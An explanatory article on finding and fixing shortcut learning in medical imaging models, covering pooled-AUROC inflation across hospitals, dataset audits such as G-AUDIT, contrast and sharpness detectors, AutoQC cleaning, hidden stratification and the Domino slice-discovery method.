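# Debugging machine-learning models for spurious dependence in medicine and other safety-critical fields

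## What is model debugging, and why is a good test score not enough?

Model debugging means diagnosing and repairing errors in a machine-learning model. Such a model learns from examples. To build one that detects pneumonia, developers collect thousands of chest radiographs, each labelled with whether the patient had pneumonia. A training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until its outputs agree with the labels. Nobody writes the rule that the model applies. The procedure favours any pattern in the images that helps predict the label, even a pattern that has nothing to do with lungs.

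Many radiographs carry a tag or metal marker that looks different from one hospital to another. If one hospital treats far more pneumonia than the rest, its tag predicts pneumonia. Such a tag is a *spurious cue*, a feature of the input that correlates with the label in the available data but has no valid connection to the task. A model that relies on a spurious cue has learned a *shortcut*. Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements of its questioners. A shortcut raises a model's score as long as the cue and the disease occur together, but it fails without warning when they no longer do, for example when another hospital installs the model.

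### Bugs in software and bugs in models

A software tester compares what a program does with what its specification requires. Nobody can write a pixel-level specification for a pneumonia detector, so developers use labelled examples instead. The model may still depend on the tag in the image even if every line of code is correct.

*Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems* (Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues, 2021) compares AI development with software engineering. Software engineers first run smoke tests, which check that the critical functions work at all, and then sanity tests, which look for obviously false results. Many AI projects stop at the equivalent of the smoke test, an acceptable score on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Mahmood and colleagues wanted developers to catch systems that are right for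 the wrong reasons before testing them on data from other hospitals. Such data are scarce, and regulators discourage their repeated use because developers who keep consulting the same test set end up fitting their system to it.

Average accuracy is only the share of correct answers on one collection of cases. Debugging a model means finding out what its correct answers depend on, which patients get wrong answers, and whether it would perform as well with a new scanner.

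*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) defines a bug as contamination in the learning or prediction pipeline that causes wrong predictions or error-causing associations. The paper sorts bugs by source to find out which explanation methods expose which kind, and its categories follow the formula for supervised learning. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise a loss L(X_train, Y_train; θ), which measures how much the model's outputs disagree with the labels. The trained model then computes a prediction f_θ(x_test) for a new input x_test. Bugs can enter through the training data, θ or x_test.

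*Data contamination* covers faults in the training inputs or their labels, which are where shortcuts start. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes an example from a public collection of chest radiographs. Radiographs of patients with a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) often show a chest tube, because a doctor has already treated them. A model could learn to detect the tube instead of the pneumothorax, and might then miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

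*Model contamination* is a defect in a model's parameters. Suppose a hospital installs a faulty update that resets some of a fracture detector's parameters to random starting values. The detector's outputs become unreliable, even though its training data were sound and the incoming radiographs are ordinary.

*Test-time contamination* occurs in the inputs a model receives in use. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, Zech and colleagues found that the archive stored emergency-department radiographs from one manufacturer's scanners with inverted colours, so that air appeared white. A model trained only on ward images, in which air is black, would receive inputs unlike any in its training data. If the developers had trained on both kinds, the inverted colours would count as data contamination, because pneumonia was more common among ward patients than emergency patients (41.1% against 32.8%)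 and the colour scheme would therefore predict the disease.

### What a test score measures

Developers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit the model's parameters on the training set, use the tuning set to choose settings such as how long to train, and keep the test set for a final measurement. Careful teams split the data by patient, so that each patient's images appear in only one part. The division guards against overfitting, in which a model memorises its training cases and fails on new ones.

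Randomly splitting cases into training and test sets does not protect against shortcuts, because each spurious cue is about as common, and about as strongly associated with the label, in both sets. Cross-validation, which repeats the split several times and averages the results, has the same weakness. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) explained that biases from how a hospital acquires its data spread equally across the training and test sets.

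The usual score in medical imaging is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, with half credit for ties:

AUROC = P(diseased score > healthy score) + ½ P(the scores are equal)

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, the share of cases that have the disease, as long as the distribution of scores within each group, diseased and healthy, stays the same. When developers pool hospitals with different prevalence, the diseased cases come mostly from one hospital and the healthy ones from another, so a model can raise its AUROC by telling the hospitals apart.

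### A worked example with two hospitals

Hospital A sends 1,000 radiographs, 400 of which show pneumonia. Hospital B also sends 1,000, of which 50 show pneumonia. A model that uses only the hospital tag gives every image from A a score of 0.40 and every image from B a score of 0.05. The pooled collection contains 450 diseased and 1,550 healthy cases, which make 450 × 1,550 = 697,500 pairs of one diseased and one healthy case.

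| Diseased case from | Healthy case from | Pairs | Credit per pair | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 400 × 950 = 380,000 | 1 | 380,000 |
| A | A | 400 × 600 = 240,000 | ½ | 120,000 |
| B | B | 50 × 950 = 47,500 | ½ | 23,750 |
| B | A | 50 × 600 = 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All | All | 697,500 | | 523,750 |

The pooled AUROC is 523,750 / 697,500, or about 0.75. Within hospital A, all 240,000 pairs of a sick and a healthy patient are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the model's scores do not separate sick patients from healthy ones. The same is true within hospital B.

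If the developers hold back a random fifth of the images for testing, they can expect about 80 pneumonia cases among 200 images from A and 10 among 200 from B. Every pair count in the table shrinks by a factor of 25, so the ratio stays at 0.75.

One remedy is to compute the AUROC within each hospital and then average. *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization* (2019) describes a centre-adjusted AUROC that weights each centre by its share of the diseased cases. In this example, it is (400/450) × 0.5 + (50/450) × 0.5 = 0.5. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) combines AUROCs measured within separate patient cohorts to avoid this problem, and the pancreatic-cyst benchmark *Cyst-X* (2025) reports both a pooled figure and an average over seven centres. However,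 the adjustment deals only with differences between centres, so a cue that varies between wards of one hospital can still affect the result.

In external validation, developers test the finished model on data from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. If hospital C uses tags that look like neither A's nor B's, the tag-reading model can't rely on them. Ong Ly and colleagues compared internal and external results for X-rays, CT scans, electrocardiograms, lung sounds and clinical notes, and found that AUROC was about 0.20 lower on external data on average, with individual drops from 0.02 to 0.37. Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, because hospitals also differ in their patients and in how they assign labels.

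A good score on external data does not rule out spurious dependence either. Doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with chest tubes, so a model that detects the tube instead of the disease can score well at many hospitals. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* similarly warns about external test sets.

### Two early findings in real data

Zech and colleagues encountered nearly the same situation as in the worked example. They assembled 158,323 chest radiographs from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia prevalence was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. When they ranked the pooled test cases from those two sources only by which hospital they came from, the AUROC was 0.861. A neural network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 within Mount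 Sinai, 0.733 within NIH and 0.815 in Indiana, whose data were not used in training.

To isolate the cause, the researchers built five cohorts of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. Overall pneumonia prevalence was 5% in every cohort, but the split of cases between the two sources varied. When prevalence was equal, the model scored 0.739 on the pooled test data and 0.732 on the Indiana data. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana scores are imprecise because that dataset had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the experiment is strong evidence that the imbalance inflated the pooled score. The study could not establish which image features revealed the hospital. Laterality markers (the metal tokens that show left or right) contributed substantially, but most regions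 of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source.

A year later Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, found the problem inside a single health system. They took a network that other researchers had trained on everyday photographs and used it to turn each of 23,557 hip radiographs into a list of 2,048 numbers. Such a list, called an *embedding*, is the network's internal representation of the input, and a small classifier can use it to predict whatever information it contains. The team could predict fracture from these embeddings with an AUROC of 0.78, and the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00.

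They then kept the fracture model the same and changed the test set. The model scored 0.77 when the comparison patients, who had no fracture, were chosen at random. It scored 0.76 when they were matched to the fracture patients by age and sex, and 0.67 when they were also matched by body mass index, pain and recent falls. When hospital variables such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order were added to the matching, the score fell to 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). The model had been identifying patients who were likely to have a fracture from their characteristics and how the hospital had handled them, and it had little or no ability to detect the fracture itself.

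A faint true signal may be part of the explanation. In a preprint with the same title, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that software had inferred the fracture labels from clinical notes and that they had shrunk the images to 299 × 299 pixels, which lost some detail. They also ran the matching test on another group's model, which used higher-resolution images and zoomed in on the hip joint first. It scored 0.99 on both random and matched patients, which suggests that a hip-fracture model does not have to take the shortcut, although that group's data had fewer variables to match on.

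The mechanism in both studies also affects newer networks. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues, 2023) reports an AUROC of 0.945 on pooled American and British exams, but 0.838 on the American exams alone and 0.892 on the British exams alone. Cancer prevalence in the two test sets was 0.9% and 31.4%, respectively. The paper calls this result an "AUC paradox", a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within the groups.

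In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) preprocessed three mammography datasets identically and could still tell from the embeddings which dataset an image came from, with an AUROC of 0.9998. One of the three consists of scanned film, which must have made the task easier. This result does not prove that a cancer model uses the information about an image's source. When they added cancer cases from the two outside datasets to the training data of a Canadian screening programme, the AUROC on Canadian patients fell from 0.737 to 0.620. All the healthy training cases were Canadian, so any sign that a training image came from elsewhere indicated cancer. A shortcut would explain these results well, but the outside cancers were also easier to see than those a screening programme finds, which may have contributed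 to the drop.

Making a model larger does not remove the problem. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) cites evidence that foundation models, which are trained on large, varied datasets and then used for many tasks, remain vulnerable. *SHORTKIT-ML* adds that a shortcut in such a model's embeddings can spread to every task that uses them. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers and concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

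### The order of work

Debugging a model for shortcuts takes five steps: suspect, locate, confirm, correct and recheck. In the two-hospital example, the team could first suspect a shortcut after seeing a table of pneumonia prevalence by hospital. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends audits of this kind, together with clinicians' knowledge of which instruments or devices tend to accompany which diagnoses. The team then locates the cue by working out which images contain it and where it appears, in this case as a tag in the corner. To confirm that the model uses the tag, they cover it, or paste A's tag onto an image from B, and check whether the score changes. They can then correct the model, for instance by cropping out the tags and retraining it on data with equal prevalence from both hospitals.

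In the recheck, the team repeats the measurements on the corrected model and often has to start again. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) describes a similar cycle as an algorithm that repeats until it finds no further weakness. Tsue and colleagues went through the cycle several times, removing the view markers from their mammograms, balancing the American and British cases, and dropping the diagnostic exams, in which cancer was far more common than in screening. The model still gave higher scores to images from one type of scanner.

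## Which cues in the training data could a model exploit?

Developers can look for spurious cues before they train a model. A medical dataset usually comes with a table of *attributes* for each case, such as the patient's age, the hospital and the scanner. Comparing these attributes with the diagnoses shows which ones predict the disease. Most imaging models receive only the image, though, so they can exploit an attribute only if they can infer it from the image. A dataset audit measures how well each attribute predicts the disease and how well a model can infer it from the image, and gives developers a ranked list of attributes to investigate. They can audit test data in the same way, since a model that relies on a cue can still score well if the test set contains the same cue.

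Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced bias Testing), an audit method for images, text and tables. The preprint *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a journal version appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. G-AUDIT extends the same group's earlier image-only method, introduced in *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023).

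### Utility and detectability

The *utility* of an attribute A is the amount of information it carries about the label Y. G-AUDIT measures it as mutual information:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y), the entropy of the label, is the uncertainty about a patient's diagnosis before anything else is known. For a disease with prevalence p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. If the attribute and label are independent, the two terms are equal and the utility is zero.

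In the two-hospital example, 450 of 2,000 patients have pneumonia, so p = 0.225 and H(Y) = 0.769 bits. The entropy is 0.971 bits within hospital A, where p = 0.40, and 0.286 bits within hospital B, where p = 0.05. The hospitals supply equal numbers of images, so H(Y|A) is the simple average of these two values, 0.629 bits. The utility of the tag is therefore 0.769 − 0.629 = 0.14 bits, or about 18% of the original uncertainty.

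G-AUDIT reports utility on a different scale, so its published values are not directly comparable with 0.14 bits. It normalises utility so that an attribute identical to the label scores 1. It also corrects for chance, because an attribute with many categories will match the labels to some extent by luck.

The auditors can compute utility from the table alone, but to measure *detectability*, or how well the attribute A can be inferred from the input, they have to train networks. They divide the dataset into several parts, train a network on all but one of them to predict A from the input, and run it on the part they left out. They repeat this for each part, so that every case has a prediction, Â, from a network that was not trained on it. Detectability is the mutual information between A and Â.

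Detectability would be close to 1 for the hospital tag, because a network can easily learn to tell the two tags apart. If the developers cropped out the tags, the utility of the hospital would still be 0.14 bits, because patients from hospital A would still be more likely to have pneumonia. Measuring detectability again would show whether the rest of the image also reveals the hospital. Zech and colleagues' results suggest that it often does.

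A network may also infer the attribute from the disease itself. Suppose that no image carried a tag and that the scanners were identical. A network that recognised pneumonia perfectly could guess "A" for every patient with pneumonia and "B" for everyone else, and it would be right for 400 + 950 of the 2,000 patients, or 67.5%. The hospital would seem to be visible in the images when it isn't. Data AUDIT deals with this by using conditional mutual information:

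CMI(Â;A|Y) = H(Â|Y) − H(Â|A,Y)

This measures how much the predictions reveal about the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis. In the example it would be zero, since all patients with pneumonia get the same prediction. For the same purpose, G-AUDIT trains a separate network for each diagnosis.

The correction is appropriate when the disease affects the input, as in a radiograph, but misleading when the label is a consequence of the input, as when a model predicts death from a patient's condition. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of injury and disease as two independent causes of death. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had the disease, so looking only at the dead creates an association that does not exist among patients in general. For such tasks, G-AUDIT measures detectability without the correction. Auditors who are unsure whether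 the label affects the input or results from it can calculate detectability with and without the correction.

G-AUDIT then plots detectability against utility, with one point per attribute. Attributes that are high on both are the main candidates for spurious cues, but a clinician has to judge whether each one is spurious, because the plot cannot show this. For example, the irregular border of a melanoma would also be high on both, and a model ought to use it.

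### Testing the audit with planted cues

To test whether the two measures predict harm, Pavlak and colleagues planted artefacts in HAM10000, a public collection of dermatoscope photographs of skin lesions. Removing repeated pictures of the same lesion left 7,387 images. They trained models to recognise malignant lesions and evaluated them in the worst case, where every benign image had the artefact and no malignant image did. With an easily visible artefact (heavy JPEG compression), the models' AUROC fell below 0.5 as the artefact's utility in the training data rose.

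The researchers also tested an "invisible artefact", a made-up attribute that they assigned to some images so that it correlated with malignancy, without changing the images themselves. Networks still predicted this attribute well above chance. The conditional measure was correctly indistinguishable from zero.

A larger trial combined several artefacts with several levels of utility. A permutation test, which compares detectability with values from shuffled data, flagged 32 of the 36 combinations as detectable. The other four all used very light compression, which had almost no effect on the models. Among artefacts of equal utility, the more detectable ones generally caused larger drops in AUROC, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80 (1 would mean the same order). This is good evidence that the measures rank planted cues sensibly. Real cues are harder to check because nobody can reproduce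 a photograph exactly as another clinic would have taken it.

The team audited the real attributes of HAM10000 and found that the data source was the greatest concern, ahead of skin colour, rulers in the picture and ink markings.

### Findings on images, text and tables

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a larger skin-lesion collection with 25,331 training images. They left out images with missing attributes. The task was again to distinguish malignant from benign lesions.

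| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Anatomical location | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image dimensions rank highest. Height and width have no medical meaning, but they can be proxies for the camera or the clinic. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, so the networks must have inferred the original size from other traces in the picture. Skin colour is fairly detectable but has no measurable utility here, so using it would not help a model predict malignancy. A model could still work less well on some skin colours than on others.

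To estimate how much performance a model could lose at a seemingly small utility such as 0.05, Drenkow and colleagues add a synthetic cue that a network cannot miss, such as a watermark in a fixed position. They vary how closely the cue follows the label, train a model at each level, and compare the model's AUROC on test data where the association holds with its AUROC on data where the association is reversed. At the utilities of the leading ISIC attributes, AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is an approximate upper bound, not a forecast, because it assumes that the cue is fully visible and that its association with the disease completely reverses at the next hospital.

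The text data consisted of 5,201 short passages from medical records at Johns Hopkins. The task was to recognise language that stigmatises patients, such as "claims" in "the patient claims to brush their teeth" but not in "insurance claims". In two of the three subtasks, one on patients' compliance and the other on their appearance or demeanour, clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups unequally, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In the third subtask, on credibility, all three attributes had low utility, but sex was more detectable than any attribute was in the other two subtasks.

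For tabular data, the team used 34,386 intensive-care records with 40 features to predict death. Many of the most detectable attributes were indicators of missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature, which appears in the input as a negative placeholder number. Ventilator use and drugs that support blood pressure were also highly detectable. For some attributes, the calibration gave a worst-case AUROC drop of as much as 0.2. Clinical judgement matters especially here because ventilation is a real sign of severe illness, whereas a missing measurement may reflect only how a unit keeps its records.

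### Detectors for contrast and sharpness

G-AUDIT needs a column for each attribute, but some cues have no column in the dataset. For example, a radiograph's contrast and sharpness depend on the machine, its settings and the manufacturer's processing software, and datasets rarely record either property. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) built "shortcut detectives", networks that each respond to only one such property.

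To train a contrast detector, researchers randomly divided 46,894 radiographs with no abnormal findings into two equal classes. They altered the contrast of every image in one class and trained a network to tell the classes apart. Since none of the images showed disease, the network could only learn the difference in contrast. They trained a second detector for sharpness in the same way.

Each detector had to pass two tests before the researchers used it. In the first, they ran it on COVID-19 radiographs from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals over the same months. A detector that ignores disease should have an AUROC near 0.5 on these images, and five network designs scored between 0.47 and 0.56. In the second, the researchers added the contrast or sharpness cue to the infected patients' images, and the AUROC rose to 1.00. When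 they added it to the uninfected patients' images instead, the AUROC was 0.00, which is also perfect separation but with the classes reversed.

They then ran the certified detectors on other datasets. On COVIDx, a popular public dataset, the sharpness detector separated infected from uninfected patients with an AUROC of 0.84 and the contrast detector with 0.81, although neither had learned anything about COVID-19. On three datasets curated by medical professionals, the detectors scored between 0.45 and 0.56. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these three contain no such shortcuts. It would be safer to conclude that they contain no strong ones, because five of the six confidence intervals exclude 0.5, although the deviations are about as small as those on the Henry Ford images.

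The team also trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford data, and tested both on the three curated datasets:

| Training data | AUROC on internal test | AUROC on the three external datasets |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

The model with the perfect internal score was close to useless elsewhere, and contrast and sharpness may not be the only reasons. *COVID-Net* (2020), which introduced COVIDx, reports that the original version combined data from five public repositories. *Data Augmentation using Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs) for GAN-based Detection of Pneumonia* (2020) shows COVID-19 images from that version with similar annotations in the top left corner, and pneumonia images with an "R" in a consistent position. Zhang and colleagues used a later, larger release, which may contain similar marks.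 Their detectors would not find them, because each suspected cue needs its own detector.

### Cleaning radiographs with AutoQC

AutoQC is an open-source pipeline that checks chest radiographs for a fixed list of known problems and corrects some of them. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, developed and tested it on images from 39 centres in seven countries. According to the trade article *Enhancing Chest Radiograph Quality Control with Automation*, the software first evens out pixel intensities, which differ between manufacturers. It then corrects inverted greyscale, the fault that Zech and colleagues found at Mount Sinai, before removing text and markers. Later steps include cropping, correcting rotated images and scoring image quality. The user receives an interactive report and a subset of images to review by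 hand.

Selby and colleagues found that the software removed all annotations from 88.5% of test images, while another 8.9% had none to remove. In about 0.5%, it misidentified jewellery or metal on clothing as an annotation and painted over part of the lungs. The quality score caught only 34% of the poor images, mainly because it failed to detect scratches and missing pixels. When the researchers excluded images with those defects, it caught all the remaining poor images.

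The researchers trained a simple model to recognise frontal views using the original radiographs, and its accuracy fell significantly when they tested it on images without text. Models trained only on images without text did well. The experiment shows that a network will use printed text when it can, but because the task was not a diagnosis, it does not show how much removing text would improve a disease model.

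The team also checked the information hospitals store in each image file's header. The field describing the series gave the direction of view for only 56.5% of radiographs, and in 2.9% of those it would have labelled a side view as a frontal one. Such errors matter for any audit that relies on recorded attributes, because random mistakes in an attribute tend to lower both its utility and its detectability. AutoQC can help by determining some properties from the image itself.

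### Cues that an audit misses

A high position on the G-AUDIT plot means that a model could exploit an attribute, but developers have to test the trained model to find out whether it does. A low position does not rule out a problem, because G-AUDIT examines attributes one at a time, and two attributes that are useless separately may predict the diagnosis in combination. The detectability value also depends on the network that the auditors train. It varied between types of model in the intensive-care data, and Drenkow and colleagues suggest using several types.

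A larger gap is that an audit can only rank cues recorded in its table. Drenkow and colleagues write that their procedure would have found known shortcuts such as chest drains automatically, but it could do so only if someone had recorded which patients had a drain. An audit of CheXpert, a large public collection of chest radiographs, could not have ranked drains until *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) supplied drain labels for some of the pneumothorax images. Non-experts did the labelling.

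A model may still exploit other cues after developers deal with the known ones. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays your knees show if you drink beer* reports on a study in which models seemed to predict from knee radiographs whether patients drank beer. The models were relying on differences between X-ray machines and clinical sites. The researchers had little success eliminating these influences because the models learned other hidden patterns instead.

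## On which patients does the model fail?

A data audit ranks the cues that a model could exploit. After training, developers can also study the model's mistakes and look for what the affected patients have in common. A *slice* is a subset of cases that share a property, such as patients over 80 or images from one scanner. Developers usually split the test set by each recorded attribute and score the model on every slice. Like an audit, this analysis covers only recorded attributes, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that the failures that matter to patients do not always correspond to those attributes.

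### Pneumothorax with and without a chest drain

A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different and carry different risks. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *hidden stratification* for such unrecognised subsets. The largest subset dominates an average score, so a model can do badly on a small one without anyone noticing. Small subsets are especially important because serious forms of a disease are often rarer than mild ones.

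Their most alarming example was the chest drain, the tube that Zech and colleagues had described as a possible shortcut. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network that Zech had trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest radiographs, and found that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then recorded, for every pneumothorax in the test set, whether the image showed a drain.

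The AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on already treated patients. The model was weakest on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, because a pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

### Three ways to find a slice

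Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding such slices. In *schema completion*, experts list the important subtypes in advance and label the test cases by subtype. The researchers did this for a hip-fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994. Its sensitivity, the share of fractures it detected, was 98.1% overall but 90.0% for subtle fractures and 91.1% for femoral-neck fractures that the radiologist classed as cervical. The method measures performance on each listed subtype, but it takes a lot of expert time and misses any subtype that the experts left off the list.

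In *error auditing*, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the drains. This requires less labelling, because only suspicious subtypes need it. However, some patterns are invisible to the expert. For *SpurBreast* (2025), Won, De Neve and colleagues assembled breast MRI training data in which all images with tumours came from 1.5-tesla scanners and all images without tumours came from 3-tesla scanners. A standard network reached 99% accuracy on validation data with the same pattern but 52% on test patients without it, because it was labelling images by the strength of the scanner's magnet. People cannot tell the two kinds of image apart by eye, so a radiologist reviewing the errors would probably have found nothing, but a table of errors by magnet strength would have shown the problem.

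The third way is to let an algorithm group the cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax cases with k-means clustering, which sorts embeddings into k groups so that each case lies close to the centre of its own group. They then compared a group with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, a difference that would have alerted a reviewer to the drains. The same procedure failed on a collection of bone and joint radiographs. Metal implants made abnormal images much easier for the model to recognise, but they were about equally common in both groups (29% and 26%).

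### From a failing slice to its cause

If a slice contains enough cases, a low score on it shows that the model fails there, but not why. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found weak slices where cases were rare, where the visible signs were subtle, where labels were wrong and where a spurious cue was missing. In the bone and joint collection, for example, the model's AUROC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The original labels marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, so the model had learned from bad labels, and some of its apparent errors may have been correct predictions.

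Even the drain result has more than one possible explanation. Only a fifth of the patients with a pneumothorax had no drain, and their cases may also have been harder to see, because doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal without one. Testing the model on patients without a pneumothorax can help narrow down the cause. If the model detects drains, it should raise false alarms on images that show a drain but no pneumothorax, and small pneumothoraces cannot explain those errors. Finding these false alarms as well as the missed cases would strengthen the case for a shortcut, although a direct test would have to change only the drain in an image.

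The remedy depends on why the model fails. Developers can collect more examples of a rare subtype or correct bad labels. But if the model relies on the drain, retraining it on more of the same radiographs won't fix this, because the drain will still predict the diagnosis.

### Searching automatically with Domino

k-means groups images by their appearance to the network and leaves the user to work out what each group has in common. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a method that also takes the model's errors into account and suggests a description of each group in words. It needs the images, their correct labels and the model's predictions, but no access to the model's internals. It has three steps.

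The first step, *embed*, computes an embedding of every image with a separate network, which was trained on pairs of images and texts to place each image close to its own text. For radiographs, the texts are radiologists' reports, so an image with a chest tube should end up near phrases that mention one.

The second step, *slice*, fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several overlapping groups. For each group j, it estimates how large the group is, where its embeddings lie, and which labels and predictions are common in it. The algorithm looks for the values that maximise

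ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here i runs over the patients, Sⱼ is membership of group j, zᵢ is the patient's embedding, yᵢ is the correct label and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction. γ sets how much weight the label and prediction get. If γ is 0, the last two terms equal 1 and the algorithm groups images by content alone. With a larger γ, members of a group also tend to share a label and a prediction. A group of missed pneumothoraces would then have "pneumothorax" as its usual label and "healthy" as its usual prediction. A pneumothorax that the model had detected would fit this group poorly, however similar the image.

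The algorithm maximises ℓ by repeating two calculations. It uses the current descriptions of the groups to estimate the probability that each patient belongs to each group, then uses those probabilities to update the descriptions.

The third step, *describe*, averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. Without this subtraction, the best description of a group of missed pneumothoraces might just be "pneumothorax". Domino compares the difference with the embeddings of thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest match.

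### How often the search finds a known slice

To test such methods, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases, each with a dataset, a model and at least one known slice on which the model did badly. They created these slices by making a subtype rare, linking the label to another attribute, or adding wrong labels to a subtype. Some of the models were real networks, and others were simulations that made extra errors on the chosen slice and random errors elsewhere.

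Domino found the known slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The researchers scored its descriptions on everyday photographs, where its top-ranked phrase named the slice correctly about 35% to 41% of the time, depending on the type of slice.

The medical tests used chest radiographs from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and short recordings of brain activity. Precision-at-10 measured the share of a discovered group's ten most typical members that belonged to the known slice. With simulated models, Domino scored 0.77 on the radiographs using embeddings trained on images and reports, and 0.70 using the best embeddings trained on images alone. The corresponding scores on the brain recordings were 0.70 and 0.53.

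The method missed nearly two thirds of the slices, even though the test conditions were fairly favourable. Every slice corresponded to an attribute that someone had already labelled, and the simulated models had no other systematic weakness for the search to find instead. Some of the misses with real networks may be less serious than they look, because the search could have found a different weakness that the researchers had not labelled. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give its users a false sense of security.

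For shortcuts in particular, a much simpler method did better on the photographs. It grouped the cases into correct positives, false positives, correct negatives and false negatives. This result is plausible because the false negatives of a model that relies on chest drains will be mostly patients without one. A team that suspects a shortcut can therefore start by comparing a random sample of the false negatives with a sample of the correct positives.

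The choice of embedding also affects which failures clustering can find. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that clustering a model's own embeddings can miss some causes of error. Training encourages a network to ignore variation that does not help it predict the label, such as small differences in how a machine acquired the image. Those differences may still cause errors but leave too little trace in the embeddings for clustering to find. Domino's tests fit this account. The classifier's own embeddings were the worst choice for finding rare or mislabelled subtypes in radiographs, but competitive when the label was linked to another attribute. A network has to represent a cue to use it, so its embeddings are more useful for finding shortcuts than for finding other faults.

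### Slices that appear by chance

A search that examines many groups will find some with high error rates even if the model has no systematic weakness. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of patients, entirely at random, and analysts check 200 separate groups of 50 patients. They should expect an average of five errors per group. Each group has about a 2.5% chance of ten or more errors, which is at least double the average rate, so about five of the 200 groups will have error rates that high by chance.

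Domino's mixture model uses errors to form the groups, so it may put missed cases together and produce a group whose error rate is high by construction. The group's description is more informative than its error rate. Developers can turn the description into a rule, such as "no chest drain", and ask someone who can't see the predictions to apply it to new patients. If the error rate is still high in that slice, chance is a much less likely explanation. Statistical bounds determine how large the slice has to be.

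*GH-ESD* (2025) builds a similar check into the search. The method is designed for tasks in which a model makes predictions about separate regions of an image. It first proposes hypotheses about what the difficult cases have in common, then scores how strongly each case matches each hypothesis. Finally, it tests statistically whether errors become steadily more common as the match gets stronger. This avoids a fixed boundary between members and non-members of a group, which is sensitive to noise because moving a few cases across it can change the error rate.

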